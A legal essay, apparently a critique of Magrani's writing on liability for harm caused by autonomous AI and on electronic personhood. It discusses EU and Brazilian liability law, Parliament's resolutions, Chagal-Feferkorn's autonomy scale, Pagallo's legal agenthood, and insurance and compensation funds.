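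This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable machines leave nobody to blame, but it does little for the injured cyclist. The chapter sets legal liability aside and treats the "problem of many hands", one of Magrani's names for distributed irresponsibility, as a problem of knowledge. Several people were responsible when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, but it was hard to establish who had contributed what. Magrani's victim faces the same difficulty. The chapter also picks the user as the most obvious culprit, which risks making the user what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

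Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think there are at least four responsibility gaps. A *culpability gap* arises when nobody can fairly be blamed, and a *moral accountability gap* when people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor relies on an opaque diagnosis. A *public accountability gap* leaves citizens without an explanation from the authorities. An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers or users are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm. They stress that even systems that don't learn can create these gaps.

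Magrani's question of who should pay belongs mostly to the first gap, because compensating victims is one purpose of attributing culpability. A patient might receive the full 100,000 and still never learn why the robot doctor ignored the allergy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the expectation that new liability rules will close all the gaps.

### What lawmakers chose

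In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives. *Shaping Civil Liability in the Digital Age* (Rimkutė, 2024) describes their procedural changes, which included rules on disclosing evidence and on presumptions. One of the proposals, the AI Liability Directive (*Diretiva Responsabilidade da IA*, 2022), covered claims based on fault. Once a victim had shown a relevant fault, and certain other conditions held, a court could have presumed that the fault caused the machine's output. This would have made the causal link easier to prove without dividing liability among the participants. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

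The other proposal became Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still applies to earlier ones. The new directive keeps liability mainly with the producer. It counts software as a product, and according to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. That largely removes the difficulty with Cole's third condition.

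The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If several companies are liable under the directive, the victim can claim the full sum from any of them. This shares liability to some extent, but only among manufacturers, importers and similar businesses. The robot doctor's patient would still need national law to sue the hospital or the physician for their own mistakes.

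By default, the directive lets a producer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Mulholland would instead make companies bear this development risk. *Nesutartinės atsakomybės už dirbtinį intelektą reglamentavimo ES aspektai*, a Lithuanian article on the EU rules, concludes that consumers can now bring claims much more easily, but that AI still needs its own liability law.

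Brazil came closer to Magrani's idea and then moved away from it. The text that a committee of jurists drafted as the basis for AI bill 2338/2023 made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems strictly liable in proportion to their participation in the damage. For other systems, it presumed they were at fault unless they proved otherwise. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 drops this scheme and refers consumer cases to the Consumer Defence Code and others mainly to the Civil Code. Under this version, judges must consider a system's autonomy and risk when they decide which liability rules apply. They must also reverse the burden of proof if the way the system works makes proof excessively burdensome for the victim.

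Mulholland (2026) published a critique of the bill in the middle of that year, while it was still under discussion. She calls the loss of the jurists' two-part scheme a step backwards that weakens both the protection of victims and liability's role in preventing harm.

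## Should a highly autonomous machine ever become a legal person?

In 2019, Magrani thought a highly autonomous machine should not be a legal person yet, but perhaps could be one day. Companies are legal persons, although nobody thinks they can suffer, because the status lets people do business through them. Lawmakers could make a machine a legal person for a similarly practical reason, so that it could pay for the harm it causes. They could also do it for the machine's own sake, if it had interests that deserved protection. Magrani argues mostly from the need to compensate victims, but he measures a machine's progress towards personhood by how much it can do alone, and it isn't obvious that this autonomy has much to do with compensating victims.

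### What the European Parliament asked for

Magrani takes the idea from a resolution on robotics that the European Parliament (2017) adopted on 16 February of that year. He attributes its recommendations to the European Commission, but Parliament made them and addressed them to the Commission, which drafts EU legislation. In 2018 he also called the non-binding resolution a "directive", which is a kind of binding law.

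Parliament asked the Commission to study "all possible legal solutions" for harm caused by robots, such as:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as car owners do;
- a compensation fund that would also cover damage no insurance covers;
- limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or insure jointly;
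- a register that links each robot to its fund;
- "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then have to make good the damage they cause.

The European Parliament listed electronic personhood as one of several things to examine, and the others do not depend on it. Parliament added that, for now, responsibility had to lie with a human. Magrani nevertheless calls personhood "the path suggested by the European Parliament", and he treats the new status, the insurance and the fund as a package.

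Parliament also disagreed with Magrani about autonomy. He thinks that human responsibility becomes more remote as a machine decides more for itself. Something would then have to take the place of the people who are no longer responsible, and the machine is an obvious candidate. Parliament instead wanted a trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's capacity to learn and the length of its training, so a person would remain responsible and no replacement would be needed.

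### From "correct and coherent" to "not there yet"

In his 2018 article, Magrani wrote that giving intelligent robots legal personality "seems correct and coherent" as they gain autonomy. He drew on David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, who had suggested making autonomous machines legal persons with their own insurance, which a broader group, including a vehicle's owner, would help to fund. He also cited a 2009 book by the Brazilian author Marco Aurélio de Castro, who argued that anything with the elements of human personality should receive the same legal status. Castro would sort robots as the law sorts people, with some incapable, some relatively capable under supervision, and some as capable as an adult.

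Magrani also quoted Parliament's list in 2018, but he used an earlier wording, which he dates to 2016. That version gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and described a fund that could receive investments, donations and payments for a robot's services. Parliament dropped both points from the text it adopted and added "in the long run" and "possibly". Some of Magrani's early confidence was therefore based on a stronger proposal than the one that passed.

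By 2019 Magrani had removed this quotation, Castro's classes and Vladeck's proposal. He now writes that the reasons for electronic personhood "are not there yet", and worries that companies could use it to escape their responsibility to consumers. He doesn't explain the change, though the objections he newly reports are a likely cause. But he argues that lawmakers cannot rule out personhood as a future regulation, because computational intelligence can grow exponentially.

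A footnote near the end goes further than the conclusion it is attached to. In it, Magrani writes that "nothing would prevent" lawmakers from granting machines a limited legal *subjectivity* in the medium term, and full electronic personality later if their autonomy justified it. In his view, it would be enough to recognise that an AI system "expresses a centre of interests". He thinks this would help ensure that victims are compensated.

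Brazilian law already has something like this halfway status. A dead person's estate can sue and be sued although it isn't a legal person. But an estate has an administrator who looks after the interests of its heirs and creditors, and Magrani doesn't say whose interests a machine would express. If they are its owner's, the owner can pay the compensation. If Magrani means the machine's own interests, he would have to show that it has any, and the machine would still need money to compensate anyone.

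### A scale built for another question

To judge when the reasons for personhood apply, Magrani uses the scale that runs from a Roomba to a robot doctor. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2019) builds this scale from eight questions about each machine. Magrani writes that the closer a machine comes to the robot doctor, the more reasonable it becomes to give it new forms of liability, rights "or even an electronic personhood".

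Magrani suggests that robots "fulfilling the four stages" of a decision might eventually need a legal personality of their own. The stages come from the military strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Taken literally, that threshold is far too low. Chagal-Feferkorn points out that even a simple drill goes through all four stages: it registers that someone has pressed the button, checks that no safety lock is on, "decides" to drill, and drills. She therefore counts only the stages that a machine performs in a way humans have not fully dictated.

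Her medical example makes the difference clearer. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and three of them died. It followed its operator's instructions and a fixed program that had bugs. A future machine might choose which medical journals to read, learn for itself how much weight to give a patient's history, select a dose, and judge whether it is confident enough to proceed without a human. Its maker could foresee and control much less of its behavior.

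The same questions apply to an AI agent of 2026, such as one a company might use to find and repair faults in its online shop, with internet access and permission to run code. The answers for the agent are a rough estimate, and the others are Chagal-Feferkorn's.

| Question | Self-driving car | Robot doctor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is its success rate impossible to measure? | no | no | no |
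| Does it handle more than two OODA stages itself? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it choose what type of information to collect? | unclear | yes | yes |
| Does it choose its sources? | no | yes | yes |
| Do its sources change constantly? | no | yes | yes |
| Does it replace professionals in a complex field? | unclear | yes | yes |
| Does it make life-and-death decisions? | yes | yes | no |
| Must it decide in real time? | yes | unclear | no |

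On Magrani's measure of autonomy, the agent gets five yeses, compared with six for the robot doctor and three for the car. Software in ordinary commercial use is now close to the top of his scale, though in 2019 he thought substantial autonomy was still some way off.

But the score depends heavily on how the agent is used. If the company cuts off internet access and limits the agent to a fixed set of files, the agent no longer chooses its sources and those sources no longer change constantly, so the score drops to three yeses. If a hospital lets the original agent control emergency equipment, the score rises to seven. It would be strange for the same program to gain or lose legal personality whenever an administrator changed its permissions.

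Chagal-Feferkorn wanted to know when product liability stops promoting safety, compensating victims and avoiding discouragement of innovation. She wasn't trying to identify legal persons. She asks whether a machine replaces professionals, because if it does, a victim's lawyer might need a medical expert as well as a programming expert, and might turn down the case because of the expense. That is a good reason to make claims easier for patients, but it has no bearing on whether the machine should hold rights.

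She concludes only that the fewer yes answers a machine gets, the more comfortably it can stay under product liability. She leaves open what should replace product liability for other machines, and even whether their manufacturers should remain liable. Magrani uses her table to measure autonomy, but she rejects the level of autonomy as a dividing line because she finds it too complex and likely to give inconsistent results. A high score may justify a different liability rule, but not personhood.

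### The open letter and Pagallo

Magrani reports that more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, commerce, law and ethics from 14 countries signed an open letter against Parliament's proposal. By his account, they held that current robots have no moral standing and should not count as capable of having rights.

Magrani answers that computational intelligence may grow exponentially. This doesn't address the objection, because more computing power would not by itself give a machine moral standing. He gets closer to the issue in a footnote, where he lists traits that people usually treat as the basis of personality, such as consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. He grants that a robot's display of emotion might be no more genuine than an actor's.

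Magrani also notes that the legal concept of a person has changed, since it once excluded enslaved people of African descent. This comparison weakens his case. Slavery was wrong because enslaved people already had the moral standing that the law refused to recognise. The history shows that lawmakers can wrongly deny someone legal personhood, but it gives no reason to grant it to a machine.

The signatories' objection counts against making a machine a person for its own sake, but not against using legal personhood to organise payment, as the law does with companies.

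In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), the Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo bases an argument on this difference, separating full legal personhood from "legal agenthood", a restricted role in contracts and business. Slaves in ancient Rome were not legal persons, yet they could do business with a *peculium*, money or property that the head of the household granted them. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality. Conversely, children have rights long before they can run a business, and New Zealand has recognised a river as a person. Pagallo complains that Parliament never made clear which status it meant by "electronic persons".

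Magrani rules out full personhood for the foreseeable future because today's robots are not self-conscious, lack human-like intentions and cannot suffer. He accepts that nobody can exclude it for ever on conceptual grounds alone, but warns that recognising machines as persons would also change the legal meaning of dignity, constitutional rights and crimes of intent. For now he recommends registries, insurance and a modern *peculium*, which governments could test in special zones like the one Japan set up in Tsukuba in 2011.

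Legislators have the power to be less cautious. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, which reminds Pagallo of Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator.

Magrani quotes Pagallo's rejection of full personhood. Pagallo calls for new forms of accountability as an alternative to personhood, but Magrani, in his conclusion, treats them as a step towards it and extends the call to "subjectivity and even an e-personhood in the future".

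### How does a machine pay?

In October 2019 a reader commented under Magrani's article that electronic personality was a step forward because lawmakers could modify it as the technology evolved. Magrani sees two ways to punish a robot: reprogram it or make it compensate the victim. A court can already order the manufacturer to reprogram it, so personhood would matter mainly for compensation. But even with a new legal status, a machine would have nothing to pay with unless somebody gave it assets.

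Suppose the robot doctor has its own account of 50,000 and causes harm of 100,000. If only the robot is liable, the patient loses half of what she is owed, and the next victim gets nothing. If the manufacturer has to pay the rest, the manufacturer's liability protects her, and making the robot a legal person has added little.

Pagallo discusses a version of this objection by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They warn that nobody can hold a robot accountable once its money runs out, and that people could use it to avoid responsibility. They point to the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body that collapsed in 1985 with huge debts. In 1989 the House of Lords held that the council's creditors could not recover those debts from the member states.

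A cap on liability also gives developers less reason to take care. In the earlier example, a developer could spend 3,000 to halve a 10% risk of causing harm of 100,000. If its liability is limited to the 50,000 in the robot's account, it would pay 5,000 on average without the precaution and 5,500 with it, including the 3,000.

Magrani responds to this danger by arguing that good data governance and a continuous debate on ethical principles should accompany the new status. Neither would stop a company from leaving the robot's account almost empty. Compulsory insurance would help, as would a rule that the company must pay whatever the robot cannot.

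Pagallo replies to Bryson and her colleagues that how to keep such machines accountable is an empirical question, and that people already escape liability when their interactions with computers become too complicated. Both points are fair, but his *peculium* has the same weakness as the robot's account, since a Roman creditor could normally recover from the master only up to its value. Lawmakers can therefore create a liability shield even without making the machine a legal person. Parliament recognized part of this danger in 2017 and insisted that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict what victims can recover merely because a machine caused the harm.

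Insurance can work without personhood, as it does for cars. The policy would have to be broader, because motor insurance covers human mistakes, while the European Parliament wanted robot insurance to take account of everyone in the chain of responsibility. Strict liability could make the claim much simpler, because the patient would have to show that the robot's prescription harmed her, but not whether the developer, the hospital or the physician was at fault. This deals with most of what Magrani calls "distributed irresponsibility".

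A no-fault fund could even cover harm that follows from a correct decision. Chagal-Feferkorn imagines a disease from which 99 patients in 100 recover without treatment and the other dies. She counts the death as 100 units of harm and the side effects of an unnecessary treatment as 10. Treating everyone would cause 990 units of needless harm, while treating nobody would cause 100. A machine that recommends no treatment is therefore right, even though one patient dies. There is no defect or carelessness. Making the machine a legal person would not help the patient's family, since a careful human doctor would have made the same decision. The fund could pay them, but lawmakers would then have to explain why the family of a human doctor's patient gets nothing in the same situation.

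Insurance also raises practical difficulties. Chagal-Feferkorn notes that insurers have no accident statistics for a new kind of machine, so they may charge a great deal or refuse to cover it. Magrani leaves open who should pay the premiums. If every manufacturer pays the same fee into a fund, careful manufacturers subsidise careless ones.

Software agents raise a further problem, because a company can start a thousand copies of one and delete them the same day. Parliament's plan to register each robot suits surgical robots much better than software agents. Insuring the company that runs the copies would be simpler than registering each copy, let alone making each one a legal person.

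Personhood might still be useful in a few kinds of cases. Pagallo lists ships among the things the law has treated as persons, and in maritime law a creditor can often sue the ship itself and have a court sell it. This gives the creditor a single defendant that is worth money. An expensive surgical robot might serve the same purpose, but a copy of a program that anyone with the files can replace would not.

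### Parliament's answer in 2020

Thirteen months after Magrani's article appeared, the European Parliament took a clearer position. In its resolution of 20 October 2020, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, Parliament said it is "not necessary" to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. It accepted that tracing the harm to a particular human decision may be impossible, and proposed instead to make the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable. It adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. According to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework*, a Belgian legal news report, members also said in a separate text on intellectual property that AI should not have legal personality.

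The liability resolution was also a request to the Commission, not a law. It distinguished a *frontend operator*, who exercises some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation, from a *backend operator*, who continuously defines its features and provides data and essential support. Operators of autonomous systems on a list of high-risk uses would be strictly liable. If a system had several operators, they would be jointly and severally liable, and each one's final share would depend on its degree of control.

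In the robot doctor's case, the hospital would probably be the frontend operator. The developer might be the backend operator, unless product liability law already covered it. The patient could claim her 100,000 from the hospital without establishing how much control each party had, and the hospital could then seek the developer's share. This is close to Magrani's proposal to divide liability by control and influence, except that the patient doesn't have to wait for the shares to be settled. She can be compensated without the robot having an account or legal personality.
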